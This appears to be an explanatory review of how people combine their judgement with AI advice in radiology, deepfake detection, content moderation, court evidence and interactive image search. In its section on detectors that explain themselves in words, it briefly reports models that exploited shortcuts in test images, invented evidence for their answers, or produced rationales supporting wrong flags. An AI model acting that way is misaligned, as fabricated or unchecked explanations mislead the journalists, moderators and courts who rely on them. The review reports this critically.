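Hospitals might hope to give AI advice only to the radiologists who benefit from it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which radiologists benefit. In their data, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an image classifier's probabilities for 15 findings. The radiologists gave their own probabilities from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured benefit as the reduction in error. For example, if the reference answer was 90, a radiologist who said 70 alone and 80 with advice benefited by 10 points.

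Averaged over all findings, the effect of AI advice ranged from a loss of 1.3 points for one radiologist to a gain of 1.4 for another. For judging whether the film was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6. Years of experience, a chest specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together.

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' skill did not predict how much they benefited from AI advice, contrary to the common belief that weaker readers gain most. They also show how a mistaken analysis can support that belief. The benefit is the unaided error minus the aided error, so if a radiologist happens to misread a film on her own, the bad reading raises both her unaided error and her apparent benefit. Weaker readers seemed to benefit significantly more when unaided error and benefit were calculated from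 the same films, but the relation was no longer significant when they were calculated from separate films. Better readers also remained better with advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* similarly found that, after adjusting for scan type, junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior experts with AI.

These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. In the chest X-ray data, 176,130 assessments came with a prediction within 20 points of the reference answer, and only 371 came with one that was more than 80 points off. The close predictions reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while the very wrong ones increased them by 16.8. Experience could help a great deal with those 371 assessments without noticeably changing a radiologist's average benefit from the predictions.

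Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined why the average benefit is so small. The two papers share most of their authors and describe closely matching designs, so they are probably not independent evidence. In this study, 227 radiologists saw probabilities from a 2019 classifier that was more accurate than 78 percent of them. On average, the predictions did not improve their accuracy, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. The predictions helped when the classifier was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

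For someone who combined information perfectly, additional advice could never do harm on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the classifier too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same film. In a simplified form, starting from even odds,

final odds = odds from her own reading × (odds from the classifier)^b

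where b is 1 if she gives the classifier full weight and less if she doesn't. Suppose that her reading and the classifier's would each justify odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If they rest on separate evidence, the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if both rest on the same faint line, the classifier adds nothing and the answer should stay at 80 percent. A radiologist who treats them as independent and gives the classifier half weight (b = 0.5) gets 8 to 1, or 89 percent, which is too confident.

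A radiologist who gives the classifier too little weight only wastes good advice, but one who counts the same evidence twice can do worse than she would alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment properly, a hospital should leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. Their classifier gave only probabilities, though. If it had also marked the faint line, the radiologist might have seen that it had relied on the same evidence as she had.

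### Rejecting right advice

A more recent trial also found that clinicians often fail to use good advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the results, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published that year. In 2023, fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans without advice, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The advice was wrong in 20 percent of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of what appears to be the same trial, in which each reader saw every case in three separate sessions.

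Correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no advice. A reader who is right 80 percent of the time unaided would then be right about 88 percent of the time. The comparison leaves out wrong advice, so it can't show whether the marks made errors more persuasive. It also doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the advice. But Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues report that marked advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

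According to both accounts, under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. That result depends partly on how often the advice is right. Suppose the advice is right on 80 of 100 scans, and readers reject 10 percent of the right advice and follow 30 percent of the wrong advice. They then make eight errors through under-reliance and six through over-reliance, although wrong advice is three times as likely as right advice to lead to an error. If the advice were right on only 60 scans, the same habits would produce six errors through under-reliance and 12 through over-reliance. A missed bleed and a false alarm also count equally in the totals.

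*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. Participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points, but participants rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

### Reading first and seeing advice second

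Making clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice might protect them from wrong suggestions, but it might also make them stick to their own mistakes. The results in *Calibrating Reliance* are consistent with clinicians sticking to their mistakes, but all its participants worked in the same order, so the order may not be the cause. Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements. Some radiologists read different films with and without advice, some read the same films again after at least two weeks, and some saw the advice only after reading the films unaided. The study found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. Deciding first had reduced over-reliance in the experiment with meals, but those participants had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

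Recording a clinician's reading before she sees the AI's advice is useful to researchers whether or not it changes the outcome. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging trainees, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That first reading would show whether the trainee had changed her answer after seeing the advice.

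The main experiments differ in several ways that could affect their results:

| | Source of the advice | Share of advice that was wrong | When readers saw the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins team, chest X-rays | Simulated | 25% | After looking at the film, before diagnosing |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Simulated | None of the first 10, then 30% | With each case |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Real classifier | As the classifier erred | With each case, or after an unaided reading |
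| Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, head CT | AI predictions | 20% | With each case, in separate sessions |

Simulated advice lets researchers choose which errors readers will see and include enough of them to measure. But a real model might make stranger errors that are easier to catch, or subtler ones that are harder. None of these experiments took place during patient care. Novak (2026) tested a real product, the commercial software qER, which marks abnormalities on head CT, but the clinicians still read the scans in an online module.

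### Results from working hospitals

EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head CT scans from routine care at one medical centre in 2021. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or shorten the time to a report. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on layered breast X-rays, also found no significant improvement from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. The Swedish screening trial did find more cancers with AI in routine use, but the software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

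One reason for the small gains may be that skilled radiologists make few errors. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicentre study, radiologists found 98.9 percent of the brain bleeds and the AI found 95.9 percent. The AI flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed, so together they could in theory have caught nearly all of them.

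But the AI also raised a false alarm on 12.65 percent of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17 percent for the radiologists. To catch the 12 missed bleeds, a radiologist would have to keep taking every alarm seriously, even after finding that most of the alarms she disagreed with were false.

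## Investigators and moderators judging images, video and text

Investigators, journalists and moderators have fewer chances than doctors to learn when the software misleads them, because they may never find out the right answer. A later scan or operation often settles whether a patient had a bleed. But the maker of a video may never come forward, two strangers can look alike, and whether a post breaks a rule depends partly on how someone reads the rule.

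### One video from upload to report

Suppose a video appears to show a city councillor taking an envelope of cash. When someone uploads it, the platform compresses it and usually removes the data about the camera and the time of recording. A detector samples frames and returns "fake, 0.93". A heatmap highlights the councillor's mouth, and a written rationale mentions blurred edges around his lips.

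A journalist who receives all this can also run checks that don't depend on the detector. She can look for the earliest copy online, ask the uploader for the original file, compare the room with other photographs of it and find out where the councillor was that day. She can also send a genuine clip through the same platform to see whether compression blurs the lips in that clip too. A police examiner would add a record that others can follow, including a hash of the file (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) and a log of who handled the file and which software version produced the score.

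Her published conclusion should be no stronger than these checks support. Often she can say only that she could not establish where the video came from, even if the detector's score is high. Readers may also want to repeat the check. A fact-checker from Poland interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said their team avoids paid AI recognition tools so that readers can do this.

### When fakes are rare

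Suppose the platform receives 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 percent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake videos | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 genuine videos | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16 percent, are right. In a newsroom queue where half the videos are fake, 95 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. The journalist therefore needs to know which queue the video came from as well as its score.

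An explanation can improve on the 16 percent only if it shows something that is much more common in the 95 fakes than in the 495 genuine videos:

odds that a flag is right = (95 / 495) × (share of flagged fakes with the feature / share of flagged genuine videos with it)

For a flag to be 90 percent likely to be right, the feature the software cites must be about 47 times as common among the flagged fakes as among the flagged genuine videos. Suppose a visible seam along the jaw appears in 57 of the 95 flagged fakes and in 5 of the 495 flagged genuine videos. A flagged video with a seam is fake 92 percent of the time. But if the software mentions blurred lips for every video it flags, the probability stays at 16 percent, however convincing the explanation sounds.

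A heatmap could also help her dismiss a flag. If it highlights a channel logo, she can cover the logo and run the detector again. If the score then drops sharply, she has little reason to believe the flag.

Agreement from a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 78 percent if the two made independent mistakes. If both detectors fail on heavily compressed videos, their agreement adds much less. Agarwal and colleagues found this double-counting problem among radiologists.

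### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Few detectors reach 95 percent on the videos and images that people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of leading open detectors fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Halving an AUC near 1 leaves it at about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Commercial tools did better but did not match forensic analysts.

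Some of that gap came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one open method's accuracy on this collection to 81 percent, compared with 82 percent for the best commercial detector. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 82 percent, only 4 percent of the platform's flags would be correct.

Detectors have also done poorly in tests on newer material. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 deepfake images, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) judged academic and government detectors not effective enough for political deepfakes from social media. It also compared detectors with a dummy that labels everything fake. The dummy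 scores well on a test set made up mostly of fakes, but only 1 percent of its flags would be right on the platform.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, show that a detector can score almost perfectly without detecting fakes. They trained one on photographs from online product reviews, which a marketplace might use to approve refunds. The genuine photographs were stored in the WebP format and the synthetic ones as JPEG. The detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. When the researchers converted the synthetic test images to WebP, its score fell to 0.7254.

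Retraining on the converted images made the detector worse, though the test score did not show it. The detector gave synthetic files in their original format a median fake probability of 0.0004 and caught only 24.7 percent of them. It had learned to recognise the researchers' conversion. Passing both groups of images through the same final compression helped, and the best version scored 0.892 on files in their original formats. Even so, when Kuturin and colleagues saved each image in eight different ways, 33 percent of the images crossed the decision threshold in at least one version. The verdict on the councillor could likewise change because somebody forwarded the file, which is a good reason to ask for the original.

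### Heatmaps on suspected fakes

A heatmap marks evidence at particular places in an image, which may suit a pasted face. But Kuturin and colleagues point out that the signs of a fully generated image are statistical and spread across the whole frame. Editing tools can also change pixels outside the area that the user selected, so a heatmap that marks the background may be right. In edits by one GPT-based tool, a median of 34.5 percent of the changed area lay outside the selection.

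Kuturin and colleagues tested whether deleting the region marked by an explanation map lowered the detector's score more than deleting a random region. For an early detector that classified 96 of 100 edited images as genuine, no map outperformed random deletion. For their final detector, 12 of 17 maps outperformed it on edited images and 8 on fully generated ones. Methods that cover parts of the image performed best, and no variant of Grad-CAM outperformed random deletion. At locating the edited pixels, their best map only matched a blob in the centre of the picture. They did not test whether any of these maps helps a moderator.

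In a single-author preprint, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) found a similar dependence on the detector. Biswas compared detectors trained on swapped faces across many generators, the programs that make the fakes. The better a detector separated real from fake for a given generator, the more faithful its Grad-CAM maps were (r = 0.94) and the better calibrated its raw scores were (r between −0.95 and −0.98 for calibration error). Recalibration worked with labelled examples from the new generator, but not with familiar fakes. So on a video from an unfamiliar generator, the score of 0.93 and the heatmap are likely to be unreliable together, and the journalist can't use one to check the other.

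### Detectors that explain themselves in words

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that scores entries on detection and on their written explanations. The explanation score rewards similarity of meaning, simple language, and mention of the manipulated objects and the evidence for them.

One entry, described in *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026), classified 93.5 percent of the images correctly and scored 0.557 for its explanations. A detector decides whether an image is real or fake, and a language model then explains that decision without taking part in it or verifying the detector's evidence. If a system of this kind wrongly flagged 495 genuine videos, it would also produce an explanation supporting each wrong decision. The MSU team acknowledges that better scores for simple explanations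 don't necessarily make them more useful to ordinary people.

A model can learn to detect fakes almost separately from learning to explain its judgments. When *Omni-Fake* (2026) removed the training reward for explanations, the explanations got much worse but detection hardly changed. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) had a language model grade explanations and found that those from FakeVLM, an accurate detector, scored badly on specificity, logic and factual accuracy. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models exploited shortcuts in the test images or invented evidence for their answers.

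*Look Before You Judge* (2026) instead has the model pick out suspicious regions and inspect each one before judging the image. With five open models, this improved both detection and the match between explanations and image regions. But as with any written reasoning, the verdict may not depend on the evidence that comes before it.

Tests with users are small and often don't test the decision that the explanations are meant to support. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 people examined ten manipulated images with explanations, and 80 percent said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. None of the images were genuine, so the survey can't show whether the explanations helped anyone tell genuine images from manipulated ones. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) asked three computer vision experts to rate 20 descriptions from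 bad to good, which measures how plausible the descriptions seemed.

### People judging fakes

People are not a reliable check on these systems. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of deepfake faces and found that untrained people often performed close to chance on high-quality ones. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged videos from two collections and were right 63 and 60 percent of the time. After corrective feedback, which journalists rarely get outside an experiment, participants reached 68 percent on both, but over the two rounds their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points.

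Training may help professionals more. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts became better at telling real images from generated ones. They judged one set of images before the training and another after it, and half of them saw the sets in the opposite order, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement.

People can also make wrong decisions when a model gives them good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how well people detect deception with a model's help. With a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they were right 76 percent of the time, because they overruled correct accusations. With a weak model, they were right 57 percent of the time. In a 2023 experiment by Boyd and others, explanatory heatmaps did not change people's decisions about whether images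 were real.

### Same predictions, different explanations

If several models agree that an image looks authentic, an investigator might hope their heatmaps will show why. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether heatmaps from different models agree. They trained small predictors on top of six existing networks to reproduce the average ratings that 25 people had given 1,367 AI-generated images for how natural they looked. The best predictor reached about 80 percent of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the ratings.

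Ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated (r = 0.84), so a model could do fairly well just by recognising sharp, clean pictures. The last column shows the correlation that remains after removing the effect of quality.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
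| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The two VGG models had essentially learned to predict quality. They would probably give a genuine but blurry phone video a low authenticity score.

When Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained the predictor on the same network ten times, its Grad-CAM maps stayed similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Maps from different networks agreed much less. Their correlations were moderate at best with Grad-CAM, low with LIME, and mostly near zero with a method that masks small patches. The masking maps are noisy, which would lower the correlations even if the networks used similar cues. Some images still produced strong agreement.

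An investigator therefore can't infer from one model's map which part of an image makes people believe it. Even if the map stays the same after retraining, another equally good model may mark a different part. Matching scores also don't show that two models found the same evidence. These maps can't be used to determine whether an image is real, because every image in the study was synthetic and the models predicted only people's opinions.

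### Matching a face

Face comparison has its own base-rate problem. Software turns the face in a street-camera frame into a list of numbers and searches a gallery for similar lists. If the gallery holds a million people and the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, the search returns about ten strangers. Every match is wrong if the person in the frame isn't in the gallery.

After a face recognition search, an examiner compares details such as ears, scars and the shape of the nose, allowing for the camera's angle and quality. But the search has already selected the strangers who look most like the person in the image, so a general resemblance is weak evidence. A heatmap over the eyes might show where the software found the similarity, but not how many strangers share it. A scar on only one of the faces can be more useful, provided it isn't a recent injury or a scratch on the lens.

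An examiner's opinion is more useful if she records it before seeing the software's score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the general case for combining independent judgements from people and models instead of showing people the model's advice. Part of its evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which people judged 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, and then saw the predictions of a detector that was 78 percent accurate.

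### Moderators and highlighted words

Whether a post breaks a rule depends on the rule as well as the post. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) note that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the correct answers. In their experiment, 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 text posts: 800 without an explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled highlights on words in the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, one label marked the target and another the dehumanising comparison.

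The rule text made no difference to speed. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of the usual 18 seconds. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on harmless posts shown as violations or on hateful posts with wrong explanations. These moderators knew the policy well, which may be why wrong explanations didn't mislead them. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could sway crowdworkers.

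The highlights also came from people, who had annotated the posts in advance, with some errors added on purpose. Calabrese and colleagues did this because the best available model scored only 53 percent at producing such labels. If highlights are poor, checking them could take up the seconds that good highlights save. Even in this experiment, three of the 25 moderators were slower with highlights, though all three had started with them and may still have been getting used to the task.

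Posts that combine text and images are harder to explain this way. A harmless caption can become an insult next to a particular photograph, and highlighting one word or one region would not show that. Calabrese and colleagues studied only text because they lacked suitable data with images, although most Snapchat moderators usually handle mixed posts.

Moderators also don't see everything. According to Calabrese and colleagues, platforms immediately remove content that a system flags with high confidence and send other suspected violations to people. Suppose the platform with 100 fakes among 10,000 videos wants 95 percent of its automatic removals to be right. If it removes 50 of the fakes, it can wrongly remove at most two of the 9,900 genuine videos. Testing such a strict rule requires a lot of data. Even if the system removed none of 3,000 genuine test videos, its true error rate on genuine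 videos could still plausibly be 1 in 1,000, about five times the limit.

Confidence may also be the wrong basis for the rule when the fakes are new. Biswas measured the average uncertainty of a detector's scores across a batch of content from one source, which requires no labels. For detectors that were weak on the new fakes, sending people the most uncertain batches worked better than sending them individual low-confidence frames, but the reverse was true for a stronger detector. A platform that applies either rule should have people review a random sample of the automatic removals, or it will learn of its errors only from users who appeal.

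### What courts ask of an automated finding

If the councillor goes to trial, one side may want to use the detector's output as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers software that an expert uses to reach an opinion but, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), doesn't clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert. The committee's example is facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button".

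A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. Under the committee's redraft of May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to notify the other side in advance. According to the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to those of the case. An accuracy of 93.5 percent on a contest's images would be weak evidence of a system's accuracy on a compressed video that several people have forwarded.

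Other questions in the note are what records the system keeps and whether someone else can reproduce its output. Kuturin and colleagues' results show why reproducing it depends on having the exact file, since two laboratories could run the same detector on different copies of an image and get opposite verdicts. The questions on disclosure are whether independent evaluators have access to the system and whether the other side has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to provide.

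Under the draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. The draft has no similar exception for a system that offers a clear explanation but has no evidence of reliability, so a heatmap wouldn't make up for missing tests.

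None of this is law yet. The committee held the draft back so that technical experts could examine it, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium on it in October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites a rule in Scottish criminal law that crucial facts need evidence from a second, independent source. This safeguard is useful when a detector's result is uncertain. A bank record of the councillor's deposit could provide the second source. Another detector would be a poor substitute if it fails on the same videos as the first.

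The councillor might also claim that a genuine video is fake, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. The US committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for such claims but is holding it in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Under the draft, his lawyer would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the video. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. Whether a detector's flag would be enough to start that inquiry depends on how often flags are right among videos that parties bring to court. That rate is much harder to estimate than the share of fakes among a platform's uploads.

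## Searching large collections with the expert in the loop

When police seize the phones and laptops of several suspects, an investigator may receive 100,000 images at once. Looking at each for five seconds would take her 139 hours. Part of her task is to find out what the collection contains and which parts of it matter, so she has no single answer to accept or reject. This work is part of multimedia analytics, in which people and models jointly explore large collections of images, video and text to gain insight.

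The machine's errors are also harder to notice when it searches a large collection. A radiologist given a wrong label can still look at the film, but an investigator will probably never open an important photograph that the software ranks 60,000th, so she won't know she missed it.

### Feedback by example

She could start by typing a query, but she may not know how to describe what she is looking for. Ruthven and Lalmas explain that people in this position can use relevance feedback if they can identify examples of what they need. It works in rounds:

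1. The software shows a screen of images, often 25.
2. The user marks some as relevant and others as not relevant.
3. The software trains a small classifier on her marks.
4. It scores the images she hasn't seen and shows those with the highest scores.

She repeats this until she has what she needs. The classifier is usually a linear support vector machine, which gives an image with features x the score

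s(x) = w · x + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that relevant examples score above zero and the others below, with the widest possible gap between the two groups. A linear model can learn from the few examples a person is willing to mark in each round.

Suppose the investigator is looking for a white van, and each image has just two features, "van" and "night". All the relevant images on her first screen happen to show the van in the dark, so the classifier learns

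s = van + night − 1

| Image | Van | Night | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van at night | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Van by day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Empty street at night | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Beach by day | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Her own marks have made darkness a spurious cue. If a dark, empty street appears on the next screen, she can mark it as not relevant, and the weight on "night" will fall. But if the collection has enough vans at night to fill the screen, she will see no errors to correct, and vans in daylight will stay hidden.

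### Feedback on 99 million photographs

Exquisitor is a research system for relevance feedback on very large collections. Jónsson, Þorleiksdóttir and colleagues (2019) tested it on 99.2 million Flickr photographs. Before any search, a neural network scores each photograph on 1,000 visual concepts, and a text model scores its title, tags and description on 100 topics. Storing all the scores would take about 880 gigabytes. Exquisitor keeps only the six most distinctive scores from each list, meaning those that are high for the photograph but rarely high in the rest of the collection. This reduces the total to about 4.8 gigabytes.

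The software also sorts the photographs into nearly a million small groups by their visual features, and again by their text. In each round, it picks the 256 groups of each kind that best match the user's classifier and scores only the photographs in those groups. It then ranks the best candidates by image and by text and shows the 25 with the best average rank.

Exquisitor took 0.29 seconds per round on one processor core. Blackthorn, the best earlier system, took about four times as long on 16 cores. Blackthorn scored every photograph in the collection, but its suggestions were relevant less often than Exquisitor's. Jónsson and colleagues explain that Exquisitor gives more weight to photographs that match fairly well in both image and text, which are more likely to be relevant than those that match strongly in only one.

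Jónsson and colleagues tested the system with 50 simulated users instead of people, one for each of 50 cities. Each simulated user accepted any photograph taken within 1,000 kilometres of its city and started with 100 relevant photographs, far more than an investigator is likely to have. The test measured speed and precision, the share of displayed photographs that were relevant, so it can't show how many relevant photographs the system never displayed.

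### Most relevant or most uncertain

Active learning uses the same loop but shows the expert the images that the classifier is least sure about, whose scores are closest to zero. In the van example, these are the van by day and the empty street. Marking them would teach the classifier more than marking another van at night, because the van and the darkness don't appear together in them.

Active learning can produce an accurate classifier from few labelled examples, which is useful when an expert has little time for labelling. But Jónsson and colleagues consider it unsuitable for exploration, because analysts gain insight by looking at relevant images and active learning doesn't try to show them. They also point out that people find it easier to judge images the classifier is confident about. They accept that relevance feedback may need more rounds to train an equally good classifier.

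A system could fill a screen of 25 images with 20 high-scoring ones, three uncertain ones and two chosen at random. The random images would rarely be relevant, but they are the only ones whose selection doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Judging only what appears on the screen

After 20 rounds of 25 images, the investigator has seen 500 images, or 0.5 percent of the collection. Her marks control the classifier, but she can mark only the images it selects. Many screens of white vans may therefore look like a thorough search even if she has yet to see any of the images that show the vans in daylight.

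Her marks can't overcome some limits. Suppose a photograph of a party shows a small pistol on a table. If none of the six visual concepts Exquisitor kept for that photograph reflects the pistol, and the caption doesn't mention it, the classifier can't learn to find it.

The user may also judge similarity by different features than the model uses. Ma and Ngo (2025), in *Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search*, studied searches for one particular video. In these searches, the user has no correct examples to mark and can only say which of the displayed videos are closer to the target. She might choose a clip for its red dress, while the model's features mostly reflect the room. The software then ranks other clips of similar rooms higher, so her feedback can lower the target's rank.

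Ma and Ngo's remedy is to show videos in pairs and compare them using several sets of features. For each choice, a model predicts which sets agree with the user's choice and ignores the rest. Pairs also take less effort, since choosing the best four of eight videos can take 22 comparisons, while judging four pairs takes only four. More than 60 percent of targets that initially ranked between 10th and 50th rose to first, as did over 40 percent of those that initially ranked between 1,000th and 5,000th.

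But these users were simulated too. Software made each choice by majority vote among the system's own feature sets, so the simulated user never relied on something that most of those sets missed. A real investigator might recognise a clip by a detail that none of them represents.

Filters carry a similar risk. Khan, Jónsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Interaction Strategies on User Relevance Feedback*, simulated users with different levels of knowledge searching three collections, one of them forensic. One task was to search a person's body-camera recordings of daily life for the moment when they walked along a green footpath to the car, before driving to work. A novice might read the description and set the filter to "work", which excludes the image of the footpath. Expert filtering helped, but aggressive filtering, especially by novices, could prevent the user from completing the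 task. Combining filters with relevance feedback always worked at least as well as using filters alone.

### Text queries and examples

With a foundation model such as CLIP, the investigator can type "white van with a ladder on the roof" and rank the whole collection by how well each image matches the phrase. In conversational search, she refines the request in further messages.

Searching by text works well when the expert can describe what sets the target apart. *Overview of the 1st International Workshop on Interactive Video Search and Exploration* (Rossetto, Awad and colleagues, 2025) lists a task of finding a man in a camping chair who places a green bottle in the arm of a large teddy bear. Someone who could only mark pictures of camping chairs as relevant would need many rounds of feedback to convey that. *Exquisitor at the Lifelog Search Challenge 2024* (2024) explains that conversational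 search was added to the system because the feedback model may fail to identify essential elements in very descriptive tasks. Examples are more useful when the expert would recognise the target but can't easily describe it, such as one person's style of graffiti.

*Exquisitor* (2024), a later paper on the system, suggests that text search can supply the first examples for feedback, and that feedback helps users write better queries by showing them what the collection contains. It also says that people's behaviour in real searches "remains poorly understood".

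Combining relevance feedback with conversational search is difficult, however. Suppose the investigator has marked ten vans with ladders as relevant and then types "van without a ladder". She may be correcting her earlier marks or starting a second search, and the software has to treat the message as one or the other. *Exquisitor at the Video Browser Showdown 2024* describes a version that kept the two methods separate and left open whether a message should change the feedback classifier or a mark should change the conversation. *Exquisitor at the Video Browser Showdown 2025* proposed showing both sets of results in one pane.

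People may also keep typing queries when marking examples would work better. *Can Relevance Feedback, Conversational Search and Foundation Models Work Together* (Sharma, Khan and colleagues, 2025) identifies this over-reliance on text queries as one of the problems of combining the methods. The paper's extension of Exquisitor uses foundation models to expand and reword the user's query during the search. An investigator should be able to see the new wording, because it affects which images the search leaves out.

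Asking users which search method they prefer may not reveal which one works better. In a study of people searching for datasets, *Conversational Browsing* (2020) found that participants succeeded three times as often with a browsing interface as with a query interface, but 70 percent preferred the query interface.

As models improve, feedback may add less to simple searches. In *A Little More Like This* (2025), several forms of feedback improved the ranking of the right image by 3 to 5 percent with smaller models and 1 to 3 percent with larger ones. The searches started from a caption of the target image, which an investigator who is still finding out what she needs doesn't have. The explicit feedback came from correct captions instead of real users.

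### Searches without a person

Software can now carry out some of these searches alone. In the 2025 competition that Rossetto and colleagues describe, Exquisitor's best fully automatic run scored 8.3 out of 10 for finding a described video segment, and another team's scored 9.9. For answering questions about videos, Exquisitor's best score was 4.2 and the highest was 7.0. On a question about the number of aerial shots in a video, every team found the right video, but all the systems substantially undercounted the shots.

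Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, built agents that operate a search system as a person would. One agent chooses the next query or filter, and another inspects the results and submits an answer when a scene seems to match. In each of three runs, the agents found nine of 11 scenes described in words. On most tasks that both the agents and human experts solved, the fastest agent run beat the fastest expert.

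But the agents submitted 59 wrong answers along with their 27 right ones, while the experts submitted 10 wrong answers. Software rejected each wrong answer, so the agents could keep trying. An investigator has no such software and would have to reject about two of every three answers herself. Waiting for more information would have helped. The agent that inspects results made 28 wrong submissions before the last hint in the task description arrived, and it rejected 26 of them when it judged those scenes again with all the hints.

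In the two tasks that the agents failed, the search system never retrieved the right scene, so the agents could not have found it by inspecting the results. Jäckl and colleagues call the comparison with experts only indicative. They also chose the number of results to inspect per query by comparing performance on the same tasks, which probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat.

### Categories that change during the work

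These tasks have a fixed target, but an investigation often doesn't. In 2014, Zahálka and Worring proposed that analysis is a flexible form of categorisation. *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era* (Worring, Zahálka and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the analyst adding, removing and redefining categories as she works. An investigator might begin with "vehicles", separate out "white vans", notice a ladder in several photographs and narrow the category to "van with a ladder". She might then drop that category and collect pictures of the places where the van was parked.

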